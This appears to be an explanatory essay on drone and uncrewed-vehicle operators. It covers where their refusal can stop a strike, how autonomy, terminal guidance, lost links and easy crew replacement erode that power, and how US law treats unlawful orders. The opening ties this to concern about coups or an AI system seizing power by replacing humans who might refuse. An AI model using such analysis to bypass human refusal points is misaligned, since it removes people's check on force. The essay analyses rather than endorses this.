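# Remote operators of drones and uncrewed vehicles: their power to refuse a strike and the pressures removing it

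## What a remote operator does between an order and a strike

A remote operator controls an uncrewed vehicle, or the weapon on it, from somewhere else over a radio, satellite or cable link. The vehicle can be an aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, a quadcopter that fits in a rucksack, a boat full of explosive or a wheeled cart with a machine gun on top. If a person both steers the vehicle and releases its weapon from a distance, it is a teleoperated system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For years, only a few air forces with satellites carried out remote strikes. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, counts three countries with armed drones in 2010 and more than 40 by 2024, and puts Ukraine's drone use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month.

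Armed force has always needed many people to find targets, pass on orders and fire. Anyone who wanted to use it had to consider that any of them could refuse. A remote strike still needs people, but it may need fewer, and software can do some of their work. This is why researchers who worry about coups, or about an AI system seizing power, are interested in a drone crew's checklist.

A useful way to study the power to refuse is to identify refusal points, the steps in carrying out an order at which a person's refusal stops or delays the act. The person who pulls the trigger has one, and so do several others, though less obviously. A clerk who files the report afterwards has none, because the act is already done.

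### A Reaper strike

The MQ-9 Reaper is an American drone that flies long surveillance missions and sometimes carries out strikes. Two people operate it from a ground control station. The pilot, an officer, commands the mission, flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator works the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. A mission intelligence coordinator gives them both information from outside. An imagery analyst studies the video and tells commanders what it shows. *The Reaper drone and the analyst behind the RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon*, from Forces News, describes the analyst's job as central to the decision to fire.

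Much of what outsiders know about these crews comes from Britain's Reaper squadrons. The RAF flew Reapers from 2007 until October 2025, when it retired them in favour of a successor, Protector. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with members of the British Reaper community and on fieldwork with both squadrons between 2016 and 2018.

Often, one crew launches a drone and another fires its weapons. Traditionally, a launch crew near the runway handles take-off over a direct radio link, which typically reaches about 70 nautical miles, then hands the aircraft to a mission crew on another continent, who control it by satellite. The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) also provides for automatic take-off and landing by satellite, which lets the mission crew handle the whole flight.

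The crew then watches, sometimes following the same man for weeks. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *It's very odd* (2014), a former RAF sensor operator said that analysts could judge a person's age and gender from the video, and whether the person carried a weapon, but that he had never made out a face himself. Lee compares the view at maximum camera resolution to that of a First World War pilot about 100 yards from his opponent. Staff in the squadron's operations room and the air operations centre in Qatar watch the same video, as do intelligence agencies. A former RAF pilot, in Geographical Imaginations' *The final arbiter*, found their second opinions useful but sometimes had to ask them to stop interfering and take their "long screwdriver" out of his control station.

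The operator gets authorisation for a strike through the ground forces. Thompson's *Cleared hot* describes the procedure as the US Air Force wants the public to understand it, so his account shows it at its tidiest. Staff plan and vet some targets well in advance, but most of his wing's strikes are "dynamic", meaning that the target turns up while the aircraft is overhead. The pilot reports the target to a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a soldier or airman with the ground forces who directs air strikes. The JTAC takes it to the ground force commander. The commander works with a military lawyer and a specialist who estimates the likely harm to civilians and property, then asks the first one-star general in his chain of command for approval. This can take a few minutes or several hours.

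Crews told Defense News that pilots often propose different ways of attacking the target and let the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) choose. Once the strike is approved, the JTAC reads the crew a standard attack brief, and the pilot tells the sensor operator exactly how they will deliver the weapon. Under the Air Force's manual, the crew must positively identify the target before releasing a weapon, even when a general has approved the strike.

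In a talk also titled *The Distance Paradox*, Lee (2019) recounted the last exchange as he heard it through a headset. The call goes out, "Crew, all confirm happy", and the three crew members acknowledge their checks. The JTAC says "Cleared hot". The pilot counts down from three, says "Rifle" and squeezes the trigger.

"Cleared hot" permits the pilot to fire but does not order it. *Inside Britain's Reaper Force* (Chapa, 2018), a US Air Force pilot's review of Lee's book on the same crews, compares the arrangement to the two keys of a nuclear silo. The JTAC must give clearance and the pilot must "consent to release" before the missile is fired. The pilot gives this consent with the master arm switch and the trigger. A crew with live weapons on board must keep both away from release until it means to fire. The pilot announces every change to the master arm switch aloud, so the sensor operator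 knows that a shot is coming and has a moment to speak.

After the pilot fires, the strike still depends on the sensor operator, who guides the missile with a laser. In a strike that Lee watched in July 2016, the sensor operator held the laser on a man on a motorbike for about half a minute while the Hellfire missile flew. According to Thompson, when the JTAC calls off a strike, the pilot does not fire or, if the missile is already in flight, the sensor operator moves the laser to a spot where the explosion will harm no one. The sensor operator could also move the laser without being told to, but whether anyone would depends on the person and on discipline.

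Lee estimates that crews may fire only once for every five or six times that a pilot starts gathering authorisations or answers a call to a possible strike. Stopping before a strike is therefore an ordinary part of a Reaper pilot's work. But the ratio doesn't measure how often pilots refuse, because the rules of engagement or nearby civilians can end an attempt before anyone needs to refuse.

### The control link, and what can go wrong with it

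The crew sees and acts only through the control link, which carries images to the operator and commands back to the vehicle.

Latency is the delay between an event in front of the sensor and the operator's command reaching the vehicle. A satellite in geostationary orbit is some 36,000 kilometres up, so the picture travels about 72,000 kilometres to reach the operator, which takes roughly a quarter of a second at the speed of light. The pilot's command takes another quarter of a second to make the trip back. Encoding, encryption, ground relays and human reaction time add to that half-second. The delay hardly matters to a crew circling a house, but it matters a great deal to a pilot landing in a crosswind, which is one reason for having a launch crew close by. Over the few kilometres of a small drone's radio link, the signal's travel time is negligible, and nearly all the delay comes from electronics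 and people.

The other problem is jamming, radio noise that an enemy sends to drown out the control link or satellite navigation. The noise only has to be stronger than the operator's signal at the drone's receiver, so the enemy doesn't need to break a code. Operators respond by changing frequency, hopping rapidly between many frequencies or doing without radio. Molloy reports that small attack drones in Ukraine worked mainly around 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023, and that by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than either side's jammers along the front could cover.

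Reaper pilots keep an "emergency mission" up to date, which is a route the aircraft follows by itself if it loses its link to the pilot. A small attack drone that loses its link usually crashes. In both cases, the operator can no longer fire a weapon or call back one that is already on its way.

### An FPV strike in Ukraine

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap drone that the pilot flies through its own camera, usually straight into the target. The pilot wears goggles that show only the camera feed. In Ukraine the team is commonly two to four people in a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the front line. One flies, one follows the map and talks to the command post, and one prepares the drone and its explosive charge. Practice varies between brigades, and no chain as formal as the American one applies in all of them.

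A strike often starts when the crew of a separate reconnaissance drone finds a vehicle or a group of soldiers. The crew's video goes to a command post, where an officer and several others watch it. Software helps to pass the target to the people who will attack it. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) credits two Ukrainian programs, Delta and Kropyva, with shortening the time between a sighting and a shot. The officer then gives the FPV team its target by radio or text message. Sometimes the team gets an area to hunt in freely instead, and the pilot who finds the target also decides to attack it. Lawyers and one-star generals are seldom involved in either case.

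The flight lasts minutes. The navigator uses the reconnaissance drone's view to talk the pilot towards the target until the pilot can see it in the goggles. One of Molloy's interviewees explained that when the video was analogue, anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency, including the enemy, could see the drone's picture and work out where it was heading. Digital links have made that much harder. Some drones now carry a Ukrainian SIM card and take their commands over the mobile phone network.

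An FPV drone is itself the munition, so its pilot has no exact equivalent of the Reaper pilot's trigger and strikes by continuing to fly at the target. The pilot's last chance to refuse is to steer away in the final seconds, if the video feed still works. The feed often fails because hills and buildings come between the drone and the antenna as the drone drops low, and any jammer near the target is most effective there.

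Engineers have responded to jamming with two technologies. A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone is immune to jamming and keeps the pilot in control to the end of the flight. Terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has marked, also defeats jamming, but it can make marking the target the last human decision. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues nonetheless found that people in this war kept control of lethal decisions while software did narrow jobs such as tracking and the final approach.

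Operators of uncrewed ground vehicles and boats can also refuse a strike, but the time they have to do so depends on the vehicle. Ukraine's Lyut is a small wheeled robot with a 7.62 mm machine gun. Its operator sits under cover, sees through its cameras and fires by remote command, so the operator can refuse until the moment of firing. Kostiuk and colleagues consider such ground vehicles still experimental, partly because their communications keep failing. The Magura V5 is an uncrewed boat about five and a half metres long that Ukrainian military intelligence has sent against Russian warships in the Black Sea. Like an FPV drone, it carries its explosives into the target, but it travels for hours, so its operators have much longer to reconsider.

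### The same authority, a different seat

Thompson stresses that Reaper crews follow the same weapons release procedures as crews in ordinary fighters and bombers. On paper, then, a pilot in a control station in Nevada has the same authority to decline as a pilot in a cockpit. They differ in how easily a commander can give the refused task to somebody else.

If the pilot of a single-seat fighter refuses to drop a bomb, nobody else can climb in and take over. The aircraft returns to base with the bomb, so the commander loses the aircraft as well as the pilot and has to find replacements, which may be close by or an hour away.

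A Reaper can stay airborne for 27 hours, or 34 in its extended-range version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, so several crews routinely take turns during one flight. Aviation Today (2017) describes a shift change in which the sensor operator is replaced first, then the pilot, while the mission continues. Crews also pass control between stations, sometimes half a world apart, as Chapa notes. The air force arranged these handovers because crews get tired, but they would work just as well for replacing an operator who is unwilling to carry out a strike.

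A crew member who refuses can be replaced quickly but not instantly. The US Air Force has its crews change one seat at a time so that someone is always watching the aircraft, and each newcomer must be briefed first. The incoming pilot in command decides whether the change is safe to make. A pilot who refuses ten seconds before release has therefore probably stopped that shot, and a target on a motorbike may be gone before anyone else is ready. The same refusal delays a strike on a house that will still be there in the evening by perhaps half an hour. Sensor operators can also hold up a strike. Whenever a crew uses live weapons or the laser, a qualified sensor operator, or one in training for the post, must operate the laser, so a pilot whose sensor operator walks out cannot finish a laser-guided strike alone within the rules.

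An FPV pilot who refuses is even easier to replace. Someone else in the dugout can take the goggles, or the command post can call another team with another drone. A pilot who turns away at the last moment usually wastes a cheap aircraft and spares whoever was in front of it only until the next drone arrives.

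## Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

A pilot can turn a drone away from a target only while flying it. On many drones, software now flies part of the way, and on a few it may also pick the target. An operator's power to refuse a strike depends on which of these jobs the software does and when it takes over.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the debate uses definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator watches it and can stop the attack. The directive calls such a weapon operator-supervised.

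The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering the weapon to its target. An FPV drone with terminal guidance therefore counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target.

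The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target doesn't count as a specific group. If a commander sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model it finds, the drone is autonomous, even though a person wrote the target description.

The difference matters to developers because autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive and non-lethal systems, need the approval of three senior defence officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review. Even for autonomous weapons, the directive requires only designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a person's approval of each strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that nobody has formally defined this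 standard.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) set a much stricter standard for full autonomy. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, given to a parliamentary committee in 2023, the ministry defined fully autonomous weapons as machines that can "understand higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. By that standard, a drone that searches a wood and attacks the first tank it recognises is probably not fully autonomous, because it can recognise a tank without understanding what the commander wants to achieve.

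Watts thought the British definition might set an unattainable bar, and objected that many other states defined the term differently. The campaign group Article 36, in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, called the definition "narrow and futuristic". It worried that Britain could promise never to develop autonomous weapons and still build ones whose computers choose targets. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, likewise presumed that the ministry had a highly sophisticated future AI in mind when it said it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry acknowledged that its definition differed from those of other states, and has since withdrawn the publication.

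### In, on and out of the loop

Many people describe the same range of weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop". With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has approved. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but the person watches and can stop it. With everyone out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones.

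People don't use the labels consistently, though. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the American think tank CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop but explains that operators can override autonomous functions, which sounds more like being on the loop. Conversely, the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must make the final call on each attack.

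A weapon can also change category during a flight or when its crew changes its mode. Operators of early Switchblade 600s, American munitions that circle while waiting for a target, mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only in the final dive. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires without immediate human supervision.

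Outsiders often can't tell which mode a military used. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had programmed Kargu-2 drones to attack without a data connection to an operator. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, disputes this. Watts, who helped catalogue such weapons from public sources, concluded that researchers generally can't establish whether a system is autonomous, because they can't verify what the operator did before a strike.

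The labels also don't indicate how long an operator has to change her mind after approving a target. Two operators could both count as in the loop even if one had half a minute to reconsider and the other had no time at all.

### Four moments in a strike

It is more useful to look at when someone or something chooses the target, when the strike is committed, when a person has the last chance to stop it, and when the weapon hits. A strike is committed when a person or program decides to attack and starts the attack, for instance by pulling a trigger or confirming a mark on a screen. The abort window is the time from then until the last chance to stop the strike, after which a refusal makes no difference to that strike.

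The table applies this to six systems. Pasika is a Ukrainian system whose drones orbit until an operator assigns them targets. A pre-programmed long-range drone flies to coordinates that planners load before launch. The V2U is a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025.

| System | Who or what chooses the target | What commits the strike | Last chance for a person to stop it | When the weapon hits |
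|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper missile | The crew and the ground forces | The pilot pulls the trigger | The sensor operator moves the laser away shortly before impact | About half a minute after the trigger in a strike that Lee watched |
| Manually flown FPV drone | An officer at the command post, or the pilot | The pilot turns in to attack | The pilot steers away, if the link still works | Seconds after the pilot turns in |
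| FPV drone with terminal guidance | An officer or the pilot, who marks the target | The pilot confirms the mark | Just before impact if the link and a cancel command work; otherwise when the link fails | Seconds to about a minute after the mark |
| Pasika | The operator, while the drones orbit | The operator assigns a target | Depends on the link and on whether a person or software flies the last stretch | After the flight from the orbit |
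| Pre-programmed long-range drone | Planners, before launch | The crew launches it | Launch, unless the drone also carries a control link | Up to several hours after launch |
| V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Onboard software, during the flight | The software begins an attack | Launch, unless an operator has a working link and takes over | After the software finds a target |

Unlike a manually flown FPV drone, a drone with terminal guidance will still strike if the pilot puts down the controls after marking the target. The pilot decides to send it there, but can call it back only if the link is working and the software accepts a cancel command.

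The farther from the target the software locks on, the longer the operator may be without control before impact. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers increased the range at which software recognises targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds. An early lock helps the drone get through jamming, but if the link fails immediately after a lock at two kilometres, the operator has no control for more than a minute, during which a bus could arrive or a soldier could put up his hands.

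A manufacturer can give operators a way to cancel an attack. According to the maker of the Switchblade 300, a smaller relative of the 600, its operators must approve each strike and can "wave-off" an attack if, for example, a civilian walks into the area. They can cancel only while their link to the weapon works.

The Pentagon directive's categories are based on who selects the target, so they are a poor guide to how long anyone can still stop a strike. A pre-programmed drone seems to fit the semi-autonomous category because planners chose its target, but probably no one can abort the strike after launch. A drone that cruises at 180 kilometres an hour takes more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometres, and by then different people may be at the target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon could well leave a person more time to intervene.

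### What Ukrainian intelligence says about the V2U

Software on Russia's V2U strike drone may choose targets as well as fly the aircraft. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's military intelligence as saying that the drone's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The V2U carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, and Russian forces were actively using the drone in the Sumy region. It navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it can fly without satellite navigation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Operators can also fly it manually over the Ukrainian mobile phone network.

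If the V2U works as described, Russian soldiers choose where and when to launch it but may never see the person or vehicle it attacks. A soldier who objects would have to refuse the launch without knowing whom the drone will target, whereas an operator watching a man on a screen can see whom he is refusing to fire at.

This description warrants caution, partly because it comes from an intelligence service at war with Russia. The recovered processor could run target-recognition software, but investigators can't infer from this how well the software works or which mode the Russians used on a given day. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the autonomy depends on Russia having trained the software well, and that the full picture is probably less simple. A CSIS study that predates the disclosure found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield.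 The V2U may be an exception to the human control that Kostiuk and colleagues found in this war, or its operators may fly it by hand most of the time.

With terminal guidance, a person still decides to strike a particular target but may lose the chance to call the strike off. When a machine selects the target, no person makes that decision, and someone can call off the strike only if they are monitoring the attack through a working link.

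### Hard cases

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, so the crew can turn away at once. If the pilot locks it on to a tank before firing and it has no link back to the aircraft, the pilot chooses the target and decides to strike but, as with a bullet, cannot abort the strike after launch.

Some fire-and-forget missiles lock on only after launch. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The category therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile. A longer delay between selecting a target and hitting it leaves more of the selection to the software. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time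 the drones arrive. A person selected the formation, but if the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what that person selected.

Landmines have no software, yet nobody chooses their victims. A soldier arms the mine, and whoever steps on it sets it off, possibly years later. The Pentagon excludes mines from the directive, which avoids the question of whether a pressure plate "selects" anything. A mine resembles the V2U in how it limits the power to refuse. Soldiers can refuse to lay it, but once they have armed it and left, nobody is in a position to refuse the killing.

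The Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to attack radars since the early 1990s, falls between the mine and the V2U. It flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source. It operates within limits on time and area, but Enemark notes that operators apparently can't always deactivate it remotely if people come close to the radar. Weapons have thus been able to select targets for decades without advanced AI. Image recognition widens the range of things they can search for.

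The last case is a drone that loses its link a second after the operator confirms the target. Under the directive it is semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target, and the operator remains as responsible for the decision as if the link had held. But if a family car pulls up beside the target ten seconds later, the operator can't stop the drone and may not see the car, because the video feed is also lost. The drone's next action depends on how its designers programmed it to respond to a lost link. The directive requires a weapon to break off or request further input from the operator if it can't finish its attack within the intended time and area, so a drone that carries on and hits the confirmed target within a minute meets the requirement.

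But if the drone loses sight of the target and its software locks on to a similar-looking vehicle, the software has selected a target that nobody confirmed, perhaps without anyone having planned it. A lock can fail in flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

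Software that can recognise a marked tank after losing sight of it may also be able to pick out a tank that nobody has marked. A designer may therefore need to change little more than a setting to let a weapon that attacks only marked targets choose its own. Enemark argues that human control means less when an operator can hand a decision to the machine by flicking a switch, because a choice is easier to change than a weapon's design. If an operator refuses to mark a target, a commander with that switch may not need to find another operator.

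## What makes a refusal real

A commander who can replace an operator by changing a software setting has taken most of the force out of her refusal, even if her job still allows her to decline. Permission to say no is only one of six things she needs:

1. She knows enough to judge the strike.
2. She has time to act on her judgement.
3. She has authority to withhold the shot.
4. The strike stops if she refuses.
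5. She can bear the penalty.
6. Nobody can simply bypass her.

### One strike, changed six times

In a hypothetical case, a drone pilot's commander wants her to hit a farmhouse where a militia leader is staying until dusk. She has watched the house since morning and has seen four children go in. Her rules let her withhold the missile. Her squadron has never punished a pilot for calling off a strike, and no other crew or weapon can reach the house today. If she declines, the children live through the day. All six conditions hold here, and changing one detail at a time shows what each condition does.

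Suppose the children went in before her shift and the previous crew forgot to tell her. She would be able to refuse the strike but would see no reason to.

Suppose instead that the children arrive on a cart two seconds before the missile lands. She sees them and wants to stop, but nobody could steer the missile clear in two seconds.

A drone unit might change its rules so that only the commander can call off a strike. The operator can still refuse to fire, and the missile won't launch. But she would then be disobeying, whereas under the old rules refusing was part of her job.

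Suppose a commander orders a drone pilot to strike a house with children inside, and also orders an artillery battery to shell it at the same minute. The pilot holds back her missile, as she is entitled to, but the shells kill the children anyway.

Now suppose that the last time a pilot refused to fire, the commander sent him to an assault company, where he died within a week. Many people in her position would fire.

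In the last version, a second crew is on duty next door. She declines, the commander thanks her, and the other crew takes over the aircraft and fires ten minutes later.

A stubborn pilot who lacks only authority or protection from punishment can still save the children, though she will suffer for it. Courage won't help if she doesn't know about them, has no time or can't affect the outcome. *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, a newspaper column by Huber, a retired colonel, gives a shorter list of what troops need for a real chance to say no: accurate facts, honest legal advice and freedom to speak up. A drone operator also needs time, and a commander who can't quickly find someone else to carry out the strike.

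### Five acts that people call refusal

A Reaper pilot who hears "Cleared hot" and doesn't fire has withheld consent, as the rules allow. She hasn't disobeyed an order, because the clearance isn't one. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, an order must be a specific mandate to do or not do a specific act. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints this and the other main American texts for lawyers who advise troops. Prosecutors could still charge a pilot who withheld consent for no good reason with wilful dereliction of duty, for which the maximum punishment includes six months' confinement.

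If a superior then tells her directly to fire and she won't, she is disobeying an order, so a commander can turn the milder act into the graver one just by giving that order.

Vetoing a machine's action means stopping a system that will otherwise fire by itself. A pilot who withholds consent or disobeys stops the strike by doing nothing, but a veto requires the operator to act. If she is too distracted, frightened or undecided to do so, she has in effect agreed to the strike. A veto is also disobedience if her orders don't allow it.

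An operator who resigns avoids taking part in future strikes but leaves somebody else to carry out the current one. Bertrand and Cohen report in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* that, in November 2025, the top lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised their chairman that a commander who receives an unlawful order should consider asking to retire. Dan Maurer, a former Army lawyer, told them the lawyer had misunderstood the duty, which he said is to try to change the superior's mind, disobey if that fails, and report the order. American strikes on suspected drug boats continued after Admiral Alvin Holsey, who had reportedly expressed concerns about them, retired early from the command that oversaw them. Rutledge reported for ProPublica that Holsey had two years of his term left.

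A junior operator usually can't retire at will. She can apply for conscientious objector status, which lets her leave honourably before her contract ends, but applying doesn't stop an imminent strike. In *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*, Mann-Shafir reports that one advice centre said it had taken on more than 100 would-be objectors between March and May 2026, compared with roughly 50 in a typical year.

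Delaying is often the most practical of the five. The pilot asks the controller to check again, flies another orbit or calls a military lawyer, and a moving target may be gone before she has finished. Military law requires immediate compliance unless the order indicates otherwise, and someone who declares that she won't comply and makes no move to do so has disobeyed. But in 1954 an Air Force review board found that a man who was slow to obey an order to go up to the barracks and go to bed hadn't yet disobeyed, because he was sincerely and reasonably choosing how to comply. That reasoning probably protects a pilot who checks the target and means to fire if it is the right one, but not one who invents checks to use up time.

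A pilot who announces that she will disobey an order to strike later hasn't yet disobeyed it. But if she announces at noon that she won't fire at dusk, her commander has the afternoon to find another pilot.

### American law on unlawful orders

The Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime for American service members to disobey a lawful order. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires them to refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. An operator has to judge which kind of order she has received.

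A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and an operator who disobeys it does so at her own risk. The inference doesn't extend to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Conscience or religion can't excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. If she is court-martialled, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, long after she had to decide for herself. In the podcast *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025), Colby Vokey, a former Marine Corps lawyer, called refusing "a gamble".

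The stakes for an operator whose superior officer orders her to fire are roughly these:

| | The judge finds the order lawful | The judge finds the order unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | Up to five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge; in time of war, up to death | She has not committed the crime of disobedience |
| She obeys | She has done her duty | The law excuses her unless she knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense would have known |

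An operator who is unsure whether an order is lawful is usually safer obeying it. She has a defence if she obeys an unlawful order whose illegality wasn't plain, but an honest mistake about the law is no defence if she refuses a lawful one. Courts can punish refusal less severely than the maximum. A soldier who refused to wear United Nations insignia on his uniform got a bad-conduct discharge, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces later held that the order was lawful. Superiors can also punish people without a trial by ending their careers. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that even military leaders need to be able to challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

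Lawyers call an order "manifestly unlawful" if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know it was illegal. The standard example is My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in 1968. A court convicted Lieutenant William Calley of 22 murders. He claimed he had been ordered to kill everyone there, but the appeal court held that a person of any level of intelligence should have realised the order was illegal.

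Few cases are as clear. Frank Rosenblatt, a former Army lawyer, gave two examples in the podcast with Vokey. Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army doctor, refused to deploy to the Gulf War because she considered it illegal, and a court-martial convicted her. Sergeant Smith, a dog handler at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, obeyed when his superiors told him to terrorise detainees with his dog, thinking they had the right to order it. A court convicted him too, because it considered the order manifestly unlawful.

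Legal writers disagree about which orders are manifestly unlawful, even when they discuss the same strikes. Since September 2025, the US military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it says belong to drug traffickers. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, argues that a drone operator could not learn from the Manual for Courts-Martial that an order to fire at such a boat was unlawful. The order comes through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and doesn't violate the operator's own rights. Maurer doesn't defend the strikes and says most expert commentators consider them illegal, but he doubts that a person without legal training could tell. Russell, in *Command and Consequence*, considers the order obviously illegal on its face when the military could stop the boat and arrest the crew, and would accept neither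 rank nor ignorance as an excuse for obeying. An operator who receives this order has to guess which view a judge would take.

An operator who refuses also has to set her own reading of the law against the government's. The Justice Department concluded that the boat strikes are legal, and ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* reports that the department's classified memo makes it exceedingly difficult for service members to refuse. They can ask a military lawyer first. If they still think the order is unlawful, one expert told ABC News, "you disobey it and you see what happens". Huber cites a Reuters report that the department also drafted an opinion backing immunity for troops who took part, which would make obeying even safer.

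The law offers even less to someone who thinks an order is lawful but wrong. Shulkitas (2026) points out in *The Discipline of Refusal* that officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable one for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. Braver (2026) argues in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* that an officer's professional code requires the officer both to obey and to disobey in such a case.

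### When the doubt is about the facts

The pilot watching the farmhouse probably knows roughly what the law forbids. University of Massachusetts researchers found that many service members understand the distinction between legal and illegal orders (*Just follow orders or obey the law?*, Kiowa County Press). She is more likely to be unsure whether the small figures are children, or whether the militia leader is in the house.

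An order to strike a farmhouse is worded the same whether a dozen fighters or a family are inside. Maurer adopts the legal scholar Mark Osiel's idea that a manifestly unlawful order is criminal in any tactical situation, so the person who receives it can recognise it without judging the situation. But the lawfulness of a drone strike nearly always depends on the situation. Even if the operator is sure that children are inside, the strike may be lawful in war if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military gain. The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders therefore seldom covers the strikes an operator is most likely to doubt.

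The Law of War Manual allows subordinates to presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. It also limits the duty to refuse when a subordinate isn't competent to evaluate whether an order breaks the rules. An operator's duty to refuse therefore weakens when commanders tell her less. Bertrand and Cohen report that, according to lawmakers, Pentagon officials acknowledged not knowing the identity of everyone on the boats before striking them. An operator would probably know no more than those officials did.

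Vokey described a similar problem on the ground. In Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, a lieutenant told Marines who had just come under attack to clear nearby houses. They threw grenades and fired into rooms, as they had trained to do, and in one room killed women and children behind a closed door. Vokey, who defended the squad leader, thought his client probably could not have refused, because the order looked like a legitimate military action. Before the killings, the Marines had studied a training scenario almost identical to one of the day's shootings, in which the correct answer to whether they could shoot was "it depends on the situation".

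Maurer suspects from his own experience that people question an order least when it comes from someone of much higher rank, the task is routine and they trust the source. He knows of no study that has tested this. A strike that a general has approved, on an ordinary shift, with a familiar controller on the radio, fits all three conditions. Software may also leave an operator less to question. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that when AI agents gather and interpret battlefield data, human judgement in that part of the process no longer has much effect.

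An operator who doubts the facts is better off withholding consent than calling the order illegal. The Air Force's rule on positive identification gives a Reaper pilot enough reason not to fire, but an FPV pilot whose commander radios a direct order to hit a particular dugout may have no such rule.

Article 51 of Italy's penal code, quoted in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* (2026), deals explicitly with mistakes of fact. An official who orders a crime is always liable for it. The person who carries it out is liable too, unless a mistake of fact led them to believe that the order was lawful. They also escape punishment if the law doesn't allow them to question the order. The American defence depends on whether the accused knew, or should have known, that the order was unlawful. An Italian operator whose intelligence officer had assured her that only fighters were in the farmhouse could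 use a defence that closely fits her case, but only after she had fired. Like the American defence, it excuses people who obey and doesn't protect an operator who holds fire because she wrongly suspects that the intelligence officer is mistaken.

### Can any soldier really refuse?

A sceptic could object that no soldier meets all six conditions. A rifleman in a firing squad hasn't seen the evidence against the prisoner, has seconds to decide, faces prison if he refuses and stands beside others who will shoot anyway. If a refusal is real only when all six hold, no soldier can really refuse, so replacing operators with software doesn't take that power away from them.

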